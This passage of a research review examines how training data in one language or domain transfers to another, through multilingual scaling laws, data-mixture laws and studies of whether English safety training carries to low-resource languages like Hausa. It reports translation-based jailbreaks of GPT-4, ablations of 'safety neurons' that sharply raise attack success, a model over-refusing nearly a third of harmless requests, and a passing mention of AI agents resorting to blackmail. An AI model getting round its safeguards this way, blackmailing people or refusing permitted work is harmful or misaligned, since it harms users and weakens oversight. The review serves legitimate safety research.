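where K is the number of languages and D_t is the number of tokens in each. They found φ = 0.11 and ψ = −0.04. Because φ is positive, a model needs more parameters as languages are added. Because ψ is negative, it needs slightly less text in each language, which is a sign of transfer.

To cover four times as many languages without a higher loss, a developer needs 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the tokens. Because of transfer, each language needs only about 68% as much text as before. Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so it still grows by a factor of about 3.8. The larger model cancels almost all the computation saved by training on less text per language. The calculation also assumes that enough text exists in each language, but the dataset has only 770 million unique tokens of Swahili.

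The same exponents help explain why most pairs of languages have negative scores even though text in one language does help a model learn another. Going from one language to two raises the capacity term (the one with N) by about 8% and lowers the data term (the one with D_t) by about 3%. So a second language helps only when the data term is at least roughly three times as large as the capacity term. That is most likely when the model is large or the target language has little data, and 42 billion tokens is not a small amount.

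Von Rad and colleagues found that English harmed Arabic when the model had billions of tokens of Arabic to learn from. But in *Mix, Don't Tune*, Jeha, Sedova and colleagues (2026) limited their models to 200 million unique tokens of Arabic, repeated up to 100 times, and found that adding English cut the Arabic loss by 12.9% in their largest model, which had 1.43 billion parameters. The best mixture for that model was only 10% Arabic. For their smallest model, with 150 million parameters, the best mixture had no English.

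Jeha and colleagues estimate that, across their models, mixing in English reduced loss as much as having two to three times the unique Arabic text. The gain grew with model size, so this calculation assumes the threefold figure belongs to the largest model. Its best mixture had a budget of about 87 billion English tokens, which reduced loss as much as 400 million extra Arabic tokens would have. The exchange rate is therefore about 0.005 Arabic tokens per English token, close to the 0.006 for English text and Python code.

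The advantage of starting from a multilingual checkpoint also disappears as the amount of target-language data grows. Longpre and colleagues compared 2-billion-parameter models trained from scratch on one language with models that started from a multilingual checkpoint. The models that started from the checkpoint had lower loss for the first 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. After that, training from scratch gave lower loss, as it did for small models with plentiful Python data. The comparison doesn't count the compute used to train the checkpoint, which is reasonable if someone else has already trained it.

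More recent work shows that the curse depends heavily on a model's design. Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, trained models on up to 200 languages. A mixture-of-experts model has several blocks of parameters, called experts, in each layer and uses only some of them for each token, so it can store more with little extra computation. Going from 12 languages to 200, with the same amount of text per language, raised the loss in the original 12 by 0.080 in ordinary models and by only 0.014 in models with 32 experts.

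They also saw the effect of scarcity within single training runs. Their largest main models at first had a lower loss when trained on 200 languages than on 12, and a higher loss only after seeing more text in each language. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) likewise attributes the curse of multilinguality to limited capacity rather than the number of languages, and also to mixtures that give too much weight to languages with low-quality text.

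An average can hide harm to individual languages. Dag and colleagues studied the computation needed to expand from 50 languages to 200. With 1.92 times the computation, the average loss in the original 50 returned to its starting value, but 32 of them were still worse off. A configuration that left none of them worse off used 2.32 times the computation. The factors of 1.4 and 2.74 come from a single fit to several languages together, so they too may not hold for a particular language.

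### Tests on new mixtures

Two groups have refitted the 2025 law to their own models, and in both cases it predicted poorly when the mix of languages changed.

Cao and colleagues were testing a rival law that uses Shapley values, from game theory, instead of fitted weights. A language's Shapley value is the average improvement from adding it to each possible combination of the other languages. Computing this exactly for ten languages would require training 1,023 models, so they approximated it from a single run.

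They then used each law to choose the proportions of ten languages for a model with 243 million parameters, and trained the model on 100 billion tokens in those proportions. The loss summed over the ten languages was 24.11 with their own law, 24.44 with equal shares, and 25.35 with the refitted *ATLAS* law. The refitted *ATLAS* mixture was 28% Japanese and only 1.5% English, although English is the most widely useful source in the original table, which suggests the refit had not found sensible weights.

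Dag and colleagues refitted the law to models trained on four sets of languages, each contained in the next, then predicted the loss of models trained on two different sets of 12 languages. Its typical error was at least 0.23, compared with 0.12 for a simpler law that counts only the target language's own tokens. The error was 0.026 for their own law, which accounts for the number of languages and experts but has no separate weights for source languages.

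Neither test is quite fair. Many of the models in the second test had multiple experts, which the 2025 law does not cover, and four nested sets of languages provide very little information for estimating separate weights in a refit. But a developer would also have to fit the law to new models. The R² of 0.82 came from hundreds of runs with many different mixtures, which few developers could afford.

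Measuring transfer may take less compute with smaller models. Cao and colleagues estimated transfer among six languages in models of 50 million and 243 million parameters, and the two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.99, even excluding each language's effect on itself. This is consistent with the earlier finding that transfer improves with size, since a correlation can stay high while all the values rise together. A small model may therefore be useful for choosing the best source language, but poor for estimating how much its text helps.

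### From loss to answers

How much one language's text is worth in another changes even when the test is a simple exam instead of loss. Jeha and colleagues tested their models on school science questions in Arabic. Adding English was worth 2 to 3 times the Arabic text when measured by loss, but 2 to 13 times when measured by performance on the questions.

If accuracy depended only on loss, the two ranges would be the same, because an Arabic-only model given more text would match a mixed model on both measures at once. The mixed models must have answered more questions correctly than Arabic-only models with the same loss, presumably because they had learned facts from the English text. The figure of 13 is uncertain, however, because it corresponds to 2.6 billion tokens of Arabic, more than the 2 billion in the study's largest Arabic-only corpus, and because Arabic-only models with the usual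 200 million tokens scored barely above chance.

Loss is a better guide to test accuracy in other conditions. When Cao and colleagues compared mixtures in models with 1.46 billion parameters, lower loss in a language correlated closely with higher accuracy on tests of common sense and reading in that language. This may be because their models trained on far more than 200 million tokens.

The developer with 200 Hausa refusals could use a well-fitted version of the law to predict a model's loss on Hausa text after training on a given amount of English, but not how often the model will refuse harmful requests in Hausa. Two models can have the same Hausa loss and refuse at very different rates, and none of these studies counted refusals.

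## Mixing instruction, maths and code data: laws that predict loss from proportions

Developers rarely fine-tune a model on refusals alone, so they would mix the 100,000 English refusals with general instructions, maths problems and code. A data-mixture law is a fitted formula that predicts the loss in each domain from each kind of data's share of the mixture. If the formula has a term for the effect of one domain's data on another, we might be able to use that term to estimate how much data in one domain is worth in the other.

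Most mixture laws describe pretraining, but one describes supervised fine-tuning and incorporates effective data transferred, so it is closer to what the developer needs.

### Fitting a mixture law

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025) show the usual procedure in *Data Mixing Laws*. They trained language models on 32 mixtures of GitHub code, books and web pages, and measured each model's loss on held-out text from each source. They fitted several candidate formulas to 24 of the mixtures and checked the predictions on the other eight. The formula they chose had an average error of 0.037 on code, 0.007 on books and 0.008 on web pages. Always guessing the middle of the observed range would have given errors of 0.88, 0.13 and 0.10.

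Once a formula fits, researchers can use it to search for the mixture with the lowest predicted loss without training more models. Ye and colleagues combined their law with scaling laws for model size and training length to choose a mixture for a billion-parameter model. After training on 100 billion tokens, the model performed about as well as one trained for 48% more steps on the default mixture.

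### What the formulas assume about other domains

The law that Ye and colleagues chose is exponential:

L_i = c_i + k_i · exp(Σ_j t_ij · r_j)

Here L_i is the loss in domain i, r_j is domain j's share of the training data, and t_ij describes the effect of domain j's data on that loss. A negative t_ij is interpreted as help and a positive one as conflict. Across five broad domains, most pairs had little effect on each other, but dialogue data helped with internet text, and code and maths data made results on prose worse.

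The ratio t_ij/t_ii is not a reliable exchange rate, because it can change while the law's predictions stay the same. The shares always add up to one, so adding the same number to every coefficient for domain i can be offset by shrinking k_i. Suppose the coefficients for loss on a maths test are −3 for maths, −0.6 for code and 0 for poetry. Adding 1 to each gives −2, 0.4 and 1. With k_i adjusted, the law predicts the same losses, but code now appears to harm maths.

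Only the differences between coefficients are informative. With either set of numbers, replacing some poetry with code lowers the maths loss as much as replacing a fifth as much poetry with maths. This rate of 0.2 is relative to poetry, so it equals the exchange rate only if poetry has no effect on the maths loss.

Ge, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *BIMIX*, left out interactions between particular domains:

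L_i = (A_i / r_i^α_i) · (B_i / s^β_i + C_i)

where s is the number of training steps. Only the domain's own share appears, so the law treats code and poetry as interchangeable when predicting maths. It needs just five coefficients per domain, but it predicts an infinite loss when a domain's share is zero. Ye and colleagues had rejected power laws of the shares for this reason, since real models cope reasonably well with text from domains missing from their training mixture.

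The additive law of Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, avoids the infinite loss as long as some useful domain is present:

L = E + 1 / (Σ_j C_j · h_j^γ_j) + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here h_j is the share of domain j, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A domain with a larger C_j lowers the loss on the target more. If every γ were one, comparing these coefficients would show which domains were more useful and by how much. Otherwise, the comparison depends on how much of each domain is already in the mixture. The mixture term doesn't shrink as D grows, so the best shares under the law are the same at every scale. In a second version, the joint law, A and B also depend on the mixture.

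Shukor and colleagues fitted both laws to models with 0.4 to 1.4 billion parameters, then used them to predict the losses of models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The additive law's average error ranged from 0.3% on one set of web pages to 4.5% on Wikipedia. They estimate that 10 to 20 mixtures are enough to fit the laws, but their main language experiment used many more. Its small runs together took about four times as much computation as training the 7-billion-parameter model.

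The target data doesn't have to be part of the training mixture. Shukor and colleagues also fitted the law to the loss on OpenHermes, a fine-tuning dataset that none of the models had trained on. A 7-billion-parameter model pretrained on the shares chosen using this law scored 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, compared with 25% for a model pretrained on the standard shares. Similarly, a developer could fit a law to the loss on 200 Hausa refusals while keeping all of them for testing.

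In *RegMix*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained 512 models of one million parameters each on different mixtures, then used a collection of decision trees, rather than a particular scaling formula, to predict the loss from the shares. Their method assumes that mixtures rank in the same order for small and large models. In a test on 64 models with a billion parameters each, the correlation between predicted and actual ranks was 0.97. That is enough to pick a good mixture but not to calculate an exchange rate, because ranks don't measure amounts. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) includes model size in the law instead of assuming that the ranking stays the same across sizes.

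The coefficients closest to marginal exchange rates come from Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aioli*. They describe how the loss changes over the next stretch of training:

L_i (after) = L_i (before) − Σ_j A_ij · p_j

where p_j is domain j's share during that stretch. Because the loss beforehand is known, nobody can add a constant to the coefficients without changing the predictions. If A_ii is 0.10 and A_ij is 0.02, a token from domain j currently lowers the loss in domain i a fifth as much as one of domain i's own tokens. The ratio can also be negative. It applies only to that stretch, though, and needs measuring again as training continues.

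### How well the laws predict

Chen and colleagues tested these forms on models with 160 million parameters and six combinations of text sources. The exponential law had an average R² of 0.991, and their step-by-step law had an average of 0.947.

Yet none of the earlier methods that Chen and colleagues tried beat equal shares on all six combinations. With up to ten training runs to fit it, the exponential law beat equal shares on four. On the largest combination, with seven sources, its mixture gave a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 28.1, worse than the 26.4 for equal shares. When the fitting runs were limited to half the steps of one full run in total, the perplexity rose to 37.7. A formula can therefore describe the data very well and still produce a poor mixture when its coefficients come from a few short runs. Chen and colleagues' own method, which re-estimates the coefficients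 throughout training, beat equal shares on all six, by an average of 0.27 points of perplexity.

Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, compared the laws on the RegMix study's 64 larger models, which were trained on mixtures of 17 domains. They fitted each law to some of the models and used it to predict the losses of the others.

| Law | How other domains affect a domain's loss | Coefficients | Average relative error | Average absolute error |
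|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Separate effect for each pair | 323 | 7.0% | 0.059 |
| BiMix | Only by taking up share | 34 | 3.0% | 0.144 |
| Additive | Separate effect for each pair | 595 | 2.2% | 0.052 |
| RegMix | Whatever the decision trees find | 289 | 6.5% | 0.136 |
| Dai and Zheng | Competition for the model's capacity | 85 | 1.5% | 0.034 |

The order of the older laws depends on the measure of error, but Dai and Zheng's law is the most accurate on both. It comes from a theory in which all domains share the same basic skills, while each rarer skill belongs to a single domain. The model learns the basic skills in any case, and the domains then compete for the remaining capacity:

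L_i = c_i · x_i^(−b_i) + A_i · (D · h_i)^(−a_i) + E_i

Here x_i is the capacity that goes to domain i, and D · h_i is the amount of training data from domain i. The second term reflects errors from having too few examples. Because of this term, domains that are harder to learn need extra data, so the best training shares differ from the shares in the test.

If a developer adds source data and keeps the amount of target data constant, the second term stays the same, while x_i falls because the source domain takes up capacity. According to this law, once a model has the basic skills, source data has an exchange rate of zero or below.

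The fact that such a law predicts best suggests that competition explains most of the interaction in large pretraining mixtures, much as it explains the curse of multilinguality. It is weaker evidence about safety training, because the theory treats the effect of shared skills as roughly constant, and refusing to help with fraud is a skill that English and Hausa requests share. Dai and Zheng argue that shared skills respond less to changes in the mixture, and in simulations their law remained accurate when domains shared up to 40% of the rarer skills. But a developer who hopes that English refusal training will carry over to Hausa needs to know the effect of shared skills, which the law leaves out.

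### Effective data in a law for fine-tuning

In *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and Xing took the concept of effective data from the study of English text and Python code and put it inside a mixture law:

L_i = C_i · (N_i + k_i · M_i^α_i)^(−β_i) + E_i

N_i is the number of fine-tuning tokens from domain i, and M_i is the number from all other domains together. The term k_i · M_i^α_i is the effective data transferred, so dividing it by M_i gives the exchange rate. Unlike the law for Python, this one includes the amount of source data, so it also gives a marginal rate.

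Their main example uses Llama-3.2-3B, an open model with about 3 billion parameters, and three domains: general instructions, maths and code. They first fine-tuned it on 660,000 tokens from each domain. They then changed one domain at a time to a third, a half, twice or three times that amount, keeping the other two at 660,000. The 13 runs give five points on each domain's curve.

The table gives the fitted coefficients. The last two columns apply them to the 1.32 million tokens from the other two domains, counting data first in tokens and then in units of 660,000 tokens.

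| Domain | C | k | α | β | E | Worth, counting in tokens | Worth, counting in units of 660,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 1.1562 | 0.1948 | 0.5288 | 0.0510 | 1.0967 | 336 tokens | 185,000 tokens |
| Code | 0.9820 | 0.1235 | 0.5235 | 0.0439 | 1.2679 | 198 tokens | 117,000 tokens |
| Maths | 0.7512 | 0.0401 | 0.4467 | 0.0430 | 1.4934 | 22 tokens | 36,000 tokens |

Li, Liu and Xing define their data amounts in tokens, but their coefficients are almost certainly based on a larger unit. If the coefficients were based on tokens, 1.32 million tokens of maths and code would be worth only 336 tokens of instructions, an exchange rate of about 0.00025.

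The paper plots all three curves as overall perplexity, and they pass through the same starting run, so they should agree at that point. If the data is measured in tokens, they give 1.68 for instructions, 1.81 for code and 1.92 for maths. In units of 660,000 tokens, all three give 2.24. They agree equally well in units of a million tokens, at about 2.26, but the transferred amounts are then a fifth to a quarter larger than those in the last column. With these units, the implied exchange rates are roughly 0.14 to 0.17 for instructions, 0.09 to 0.11 for code and 0.03 for maths, hundreds of times higher than under the literal reading in tokens.

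The agreement is also a problem, because we wouldn't expect the curves to meet if each one described the loss in its own domain, as it does in the formula. With 5 million tokens of training data, the same model's perplexity was 3.7 on instructions, 2.2 on code and 1.6 on maths. The coefficients therefore seem to describe performance on all three domains together, in which case the figure of 185,000 doesn't measure how much maths and code data helps with instructions.

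### What five points can determine

Even with the right loss, the fit could not separate transfer from other causes. Each curve has five coefficients and five points. Because the data from other domains stays constant along a curve, k · M^α is a single fixed number, which infinitely many combinations of k and α produce. These combinations fit the five points equally well but give different predictions for a developer with more source data. With the fitted α of 0.53 for instructions, multiplying the source data by 100 multiplies its value by 11, but with an α of 0.9 it would multiply its value by 63.

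The fit estimates the amount of transfer only from how the loss curve bends. If a model gains little from its first instruction examples, the formula treats it as having already learned from the maths and code data. But Llama's pretraining could produce the same bend.

Separating the two requires an experiment that varies the source data while holding the target data constant. The 13 runs already do this, because the amounts of maths and code data stay the same when the amount of instruction data changes. Tripling the instruction data lowered perplexity on both maths and code, which is direct evidence of transfer. However, the fit for each domain uses only the runs in which that domain's own data varies.

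The method also caps the exchange rate at one. During fitting, k · M^α may not exceed M, so source data can never count for more than the same amount of target data. Like the law for Python, the formula can't produce a negative rate.

A limit of one makes sense if target data is always the best data for the target. *When do data mixtures improve scaling laws?* (2026) studies an idealised regression problem and finds that when two datasets have the same pattern of variation, the best achievable error depends on their combined size, so examples from either count about equally.

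However, Li, Liu and Xing report a result that exceeds their own limit. They fine-tuned a model for medical questions with a budget of 10 million tokens, and their method recommended 67.7% general instructions and 32.3% medical data. This mixture gave a perplexity of 5.42 and an accuracy of 76.8% on the medical test, while 10 million medical tokens gave 5.48 and 76.4%. The 6.77 million general tokens were therefore worth slightly more than the same number of medical tokens. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but Anthropic's work on blackmail by AI agents also contains a rate above one.

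It is unclear how the method arrived at 67.7%. With s general tokens, the formula gives 10,000,000 − s + k · s^α effective medical tokens. Swapping one more medical token for a general one helps only while the general token is worth more than the medical token it replaces. Given the limit on k, and an α below one, that stops before s reaches about 243,000, or 2.4% of the budget. The method probably fitted one curve to how medical loss changes with general data and another to how it changes with medical data, then minimised their sum. That could produce a good mixture, but it doesn't use the transfer term as an exchange rate between general and medical tokens.

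### The test against grid search

Li, Liu and Xing also compared their recommended mixtures with 21 others, which covered the possible shares of instructions, maths and code in steps of one-eighth. They tested four models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, with budgets of 5, 20 and 200 million tokens. On average, the overall perplexity of their mixture was 0.66% higher than that of the best of the 21, though the paper's abstract describes this as a gap in per-domain loss. The average gap is about 1.9% when compared with the best perplexity in each domain, which may come from a different mixture for each domain.

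A gap of this size can still represent a lot of data. For the 8-billion-parameter model with 200 million tokens, the recommended mixture reached a perplexity of 2.076, 1.1% higher than the 2.054 of the best grid mixture. With 20 million tokens, the best grid mixture reached 2.163. If perplexity falls steadily with the logarithm of the data, the best grid mixtures would have needed only about 125 million tokens to match what the recommended mixture achieved with 200 million.

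The comparison also provides almost no evidence about transfer. With the coefficients in the table and data counted in units of 660,000 tokens, the law's best mixture for a budget of 20 million tokens is 42% instructions, 26% maths and 32% code. Setting all three transfer terms to zero changes this only to 43%, 25% and 32%. The mixture depends almost entirely on how quickly each domain's own data stops helping, so it could do well even if the exchange rates were badly wrong.

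### Safety data in the mixture

Li, Liu and Xing included safety data as a domain when they fitted their law. They divided Tülu 3, an open collection of fine-tuning data, into general chat, knowledge, maths, code, precise instructions and safety. For a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, their method raised the share of safety data from 4.65% to 25.25% and cut the share of maths from 57.77% to 12.81%.

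With over five times the share of safety data, the model's safety score rose from 47.4 to 52.7, while its score on school maths problems fell from 86.1 to 80.4. Its perplexity on held-out safety data barely changed, rising from 2.214 to 2.231, so it did not predict safety examples any better. The safety score was an average of two tests, one of toxic language and one of common falsehoods, and neither measures how often a model refuses harmful requests.

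In their experiments with Orca, another fine-tuning collection, the lowest loss came with some of the worst safety scores. Orca's domains are its source datasets, and it has no separate safety domain. The table shows the results for the same Llama model on the same two safety tests.

| Shares of the Orca data | Average perplexity | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended by the law | 1.643 | 44.3 |
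| Equal numbers of examples | 1.644 | 41.9 |
| Equal numbers of tokens | 1.666 | 49.4 |
| Original | 1.668 | 51.1 |

Choosing the mixture by loss would have lowered safety by more than six points compared with leaving the collection unchanged. Li, Liu and Xing attribute the mismatch to held-out data that differed from the tests, and recommend defining domains by skill, as Tülu 3 does.

Research on mixtures has mostly focused on loss and general ability. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, that pretraining on narrow or biased sources may make later safety training harder. They also list poor transfer of mixtures between domains, models and objectives as a central problem. Nobody seems to have published a mixture law that predicts a safety outcome such as a refusal rate, though one may exist because the literature is growing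 fast.

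## Safety training in English and behaviour in other languages

Two studies from 2024 seem to disagree about whether safety training carries over from one language to another. In one, safety training in English made models much less likely to write toxic text in many languages. In the other, safety training helped in languages such as French but did little in languages such as Hausa. Both studies measured the text the models wrote rather than their loss.

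### Toxic text in 17 languages

In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) trained six models on 24,576 English prompts, each paired with a toxic continuation and a harmless one. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred text in each pair more likely and the rejected text less likely.

They then tested the models in 17 languages, using about 1,000 prompts that tend to draw out toxic text. Each model wrote 25 short continuations per prompt. The table gives the share of prompts for which at least one continuation was toxic, averaged over the languages.

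| Model | Before | After English training |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT (1.3 billion parameters) | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM (1.7 billion) | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM (7.1 billion) | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya-23 (8 billion) | 56.8% | 23.2% |

These models are now old, but the effect is still strikingly large. The four larger models improved less than the two smallest, probably because the researchers updated under 2% of the larger models' parameters but all of the smallest models' parameters.

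In mGPT, toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, the four languages with the least text in its pretraining data. None of the 17 languages tested was low-resource, because the tool that scored toxicity didn't cover any.

### Harmful requests in low-resource languages

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, studied harmful requests instead, and included low-resource languages. They first gave GPT-4 translations of a set of requests. At most 2% of its relevant answers were harmful in each of nine high-resource languages, compared with 25% to 38% in each of nine low-resource languages, including 32% in Hausa.

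To test whether training could close such a gap, they translated a dataset of human preferences into five high-resource and five low-resource languages and trained Llama 2 on all ten. The table compares the results with those of Meta's chat version of the model.

| Training | Harmful answers, high-resource | Harmful answers, low-resource |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57.4% | 70.6% |
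| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 66.0% | 78.0% |
| Meta's chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% |

These rates leave out irrelevant answers, which made up about three quarters of the untrained model's output in low-resource languages.

Reinforcement learning did worse than fine-tuning alone because the reward model, which learns from human preferences to score responses, scored them inaccurately. It picked the better of two responses 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages and 49.4% of the time in low-resource ones, which is no better than chance.

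Shen and colleagues also fine-tuned on one language at a time. Training in a high-resource language helped only in high-resource languages, and training in a low-resource language helped in neither group. The second result makes it hard to say how many examples in one language equal one in another, because if Hausa examples don't make a model safer in Hausa, no number of them can match an improvement from English ones.

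Shen and colleagues blame a lack of pretraining text in low-resource languages. To test this, they fine-tuned a version of Llama 2 that had received extra multilingual pretraining. Its harmful rate in low-resource languages was 68.2%, compared with 70.6% without the extra pretraining. But the rate in high-resource languages was also 2.4 points lower, so the test is weak evidence for their explanation.

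Later work mostly supports the pessimistic view. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies selected from about 1,500. In one of the earliest, attackers got past GPT-4's safeguards for 79% of harmful requests by translating them into low-resource languages, compared with under 15% for high-resource languages. The reviewers attribute such failures to uneven pretraining, too little preference data from native speakers, and safety representations that transfer poorly.

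Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, examined those representations directly in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. The researchers averaged the hidden states for harmful English prompts and subtracted the average for harmless ones. Earlier research had linked the resulting direction, r_en, to refusal. They calculated the same difference in each African language, r_t, and measured how much of the English direction it contained:

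retained share = (r_en · r_t) / (r_en · r_en)

The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. If harmful Hausa prompts shifted the hidden state exactly as harmful English ones do, the share would be 100%. For literal translations into Hausa, the share was between −1.6% and 1.0% in three models. Across those models and four languages, it was below 10% in 11 of the 12 model-language pairs and 27% for Swahili in a Llama model.

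These percentages aren't refusal rates, because Oppong and colleagues didn't count refusals. A model might refuse harmful Hausa requests through a mechanism that the English direction doesn't capture.

Attack success rates for newer models are much less uniform. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) turned 200 harmful English requests into prompts in 60 languages and added closely matched harmless prompts. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model fulfilled and the share of harmless ones it refused.

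| Model | Harmful, original English | Harmful, translated | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 4.6% |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 5.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 31.8% |

Qwen3.5 is almost as safe in the other languages as in English, and Llama 3.3 is least safe in English. We can't tell from these results whether English training carried over or the developers trained on many languages. GPT-OSS-20B achieved its safety partly by refusing nearly a third of the harmless requests, although that figure is probably too high because human raters agreed that a "harmless" prompt was harmless only 65% of the time.

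### What could explain the difference

The two 2024 studies trained different behaviours. To avoid toxic text, a model only has to make certain words and ideas less likely. Li, Yong and Bach traced much of mGPT's toxicity to 36 of its 196,608 neurons, units that respond to particular patterns and make certain words more likely. Some of the 36 promoted sexual or insulting words in several languages at once. When the researchers turned all 36 down by hand, the average toxicity score across the 17 languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032. Training in English also reduced the activity of these neurons.

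Refusing a harmful request is harder because the model has to work out what the request is for. For example, a polite question about how to build a bomb contains no toxic words.

The contrast might be due to pretraining coverage rather than this difference. Both studies found improvements in languages with plenty of pretraining text, and the failures came in languages that only Shen and colleagues tested. Training both behaviours in the same model and testing them in the same languages would separate the two explanations, but neither study did this.

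More recent results show that refusal can transfer to another language if the model knows that language well enough. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on safety data in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. The table shows the success rate of MultiJail attacks on the model in six languages absent from the safety data.

| Language | Before | After supervised fine-tuning |
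|---|---|---|
| Italian | 14.0% | 6.0% |
| Vietnamese | 10.5% | 4.8% |
| Korean | 13.3% | 5.7% |
| Thai | 9.5% | 2.5% |
| Javanese | 19.7% | 35.9% |
| Swahili | 94.9% | 96.2% |

One training run therefore helped in four new languages, did not help in Swahili and did harm in Javanese. On a second test, the Javanese rate fell slightly, from 18.0% to 16.6%, so whether the training helps or harms can depend on the test as well as the language.

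Transfer may also depend on how similar the model's internal representations of the two languages are. In mGPT, toxicity fell more in languages whose sentences had representations closer to those of their English translations, with a correlation of 0.73. But von Rad and colleagues found that changing the tokenizer to make representations more similar didn't improve transfer, as measured by loss. Perhaps similarity and transfer both depend on how much text in the language the model was trained on.

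### Shared neurons and pathways

Two studies from 2026 looked for the parts of a model that carry refusal from English to other languages. The first, *Who Transfers Safety?* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), examined neurons in the attention layers, which move information between words.

For each language, the researchers ran a model on 802 jailbreak queries (requests designed to get past its safeguards) and 1,000 ordinary ones. They switched off neurons and measured how much the model's output representation changed. In each layer, they listed the 3% of neurons that mattered most for the jailbreak queries, then removed any that mattered equally for the ordinary ones. They called the remaining neurons that language's safety neurons, and those also on the English list shared safety neurons.

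Disabling all of a language's safety neurons in Qwen3-8B raised the average attack success rate on AdvBench-x, a translated set of harmful requests, from 15.6% to 41.5%. Disabling the same number of random neurons barely changed it. Disabling only the shared neurons raised the rate in languages other than English from 18.1% to 27.6%. In Llama 3.1, the shared neurons accounted for even less of the effect, 6 percentage points compared with 37 for the full set. Zhang and colleagues call the shared neurons the backbone of safety in other languages, but these results suggest that neurons specific to each language also contribute substantially.

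The second study, *Who Bridges Safety?* (Miao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), looked for connected chains of neurons. It started with safety neurons in the feed-forward layers, which process each word separately. It linked two neurons in neighbouring layers if they switched on together more for harmful queries than for ordinary ones. It also linked them if setting the earlier neuron to its usual value for ordinary queries changed the later one more than random interventions did. The links form a safety pathway for each language, and the shared part is where that pathway overlaps with the English one.

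Disabling the shared part in Qwen3-8B raised attack success on AdvBench-x from 32.5% to 91.7%, while disabling random pathways left it at 32.3%. Disabling the whole pathway raised it less, to 82.7%. The shared part therefore matters to refusal in that model, but the effects of disabling different parts of a pathway don't simply add up.

Both groups then trained only the English safety neurons or pathway, which make up under 1% of each model's parameters. They compared English data alone with English data plus translations. Each cell gives the attack success rate before training, after English-only training, and after training with translations.

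| Model | Study | AdvBench-x | MultiJail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Zhang and colleagues | 7.8% → 42.9% → 0.3% | 10.9% → 23.5% → 1.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Miao and colleagues | 3.8% → 1.2% → 0.2% | 12.3% → 3.9% → 2.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Zhang and colleagues | 15.6% → 12.2% → 1.1% | 19.9% → 21.7% → 8.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Miao and colleagues | 22.8% → 5.9% → 1.8% | 15.2% → 23.4% → 8.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Zhang and colleagues | 30.2% → 7.2% → 0.2% | 31.5% → 11.0% → 2.2% |

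The two studies differ on whether English data helps Gemma at all. They also differ in the kinds of neurons trained, the learning rates and the languages averaged over, any of which might have reversed the result. The effect sizes are also uncertain. Miao and colleagues report starting rates on MultiJail of 15.2%, 28.1% and 43.9% for Qwen3-8B in different tables, partly because the set of languages changes.

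Adding translations gave the lowest rate in every row, but it also added examples, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the languages rather than the extra data.

Translations into other languages can also make a model safer in a language that the training data leaves out. When Zhang and colleagues left Bengali out of Llama 3.1's training data, the success rate of attacks in Bengali still fell from roughly 70% to 13% on one test and 15% on the other. With Bengali included, the rates were 0.6% and 6.0%. Data in other languages was therefore enough to achieve most of the reduction. Nobody measured how much Bengali data would have achieved the same, so these results don't give an exchange rate.

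### When two languages' gradients agree

Miao and colleagues also offer a theory of when transfer works. A gradient lists how quickly the loss would change as each parameter increases, and training moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Let g_en be the gradient of the loss on English refusals and g_ha the gradient on Hausa refusals. If a model takes a step of size η on the English loss plus α times the Hausa loss, the Hausa loss changes by approximately

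ΔL_ha ≈ −η · (g_en · g_ha + α · g_ha · g_ha)

The sums cover only parameters in the shared pathway, because training freezes everything outside the English pathway and the theory assumes that parameters outside the Hausa pathway have almost no effect on the Hausa loss.

The first term is the contribution of the English data. It is positive if the two gradients mostly move the parameters in the same direction, and negative if they mostly move them in opposite directions. The second term is the contribution of the Hausa data and can't be negative. Because the first term can be negative, two languages can share a pathway and still interfere with each other.

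Dividing the English term by the Hausa term, with both losses weighted equally, gives a marginal exchange rate for loss:

rate = (g_en · g_ha) / (g_ha · g_ha)

For a model with two parameters and an invented Hausa gradient of (2, 1), the denominator is 2² + 1² = 5. An English gradient of (1, −1) then gives a rate of 1/5 = 0.2, while (1, −3) gives −0.2 and (4, 2) gives 2. The formula can produce all three kinds of exchange rate. Like the step-by-step mixture law from Chen and colleagues, it holds only for the next small stretch of training.

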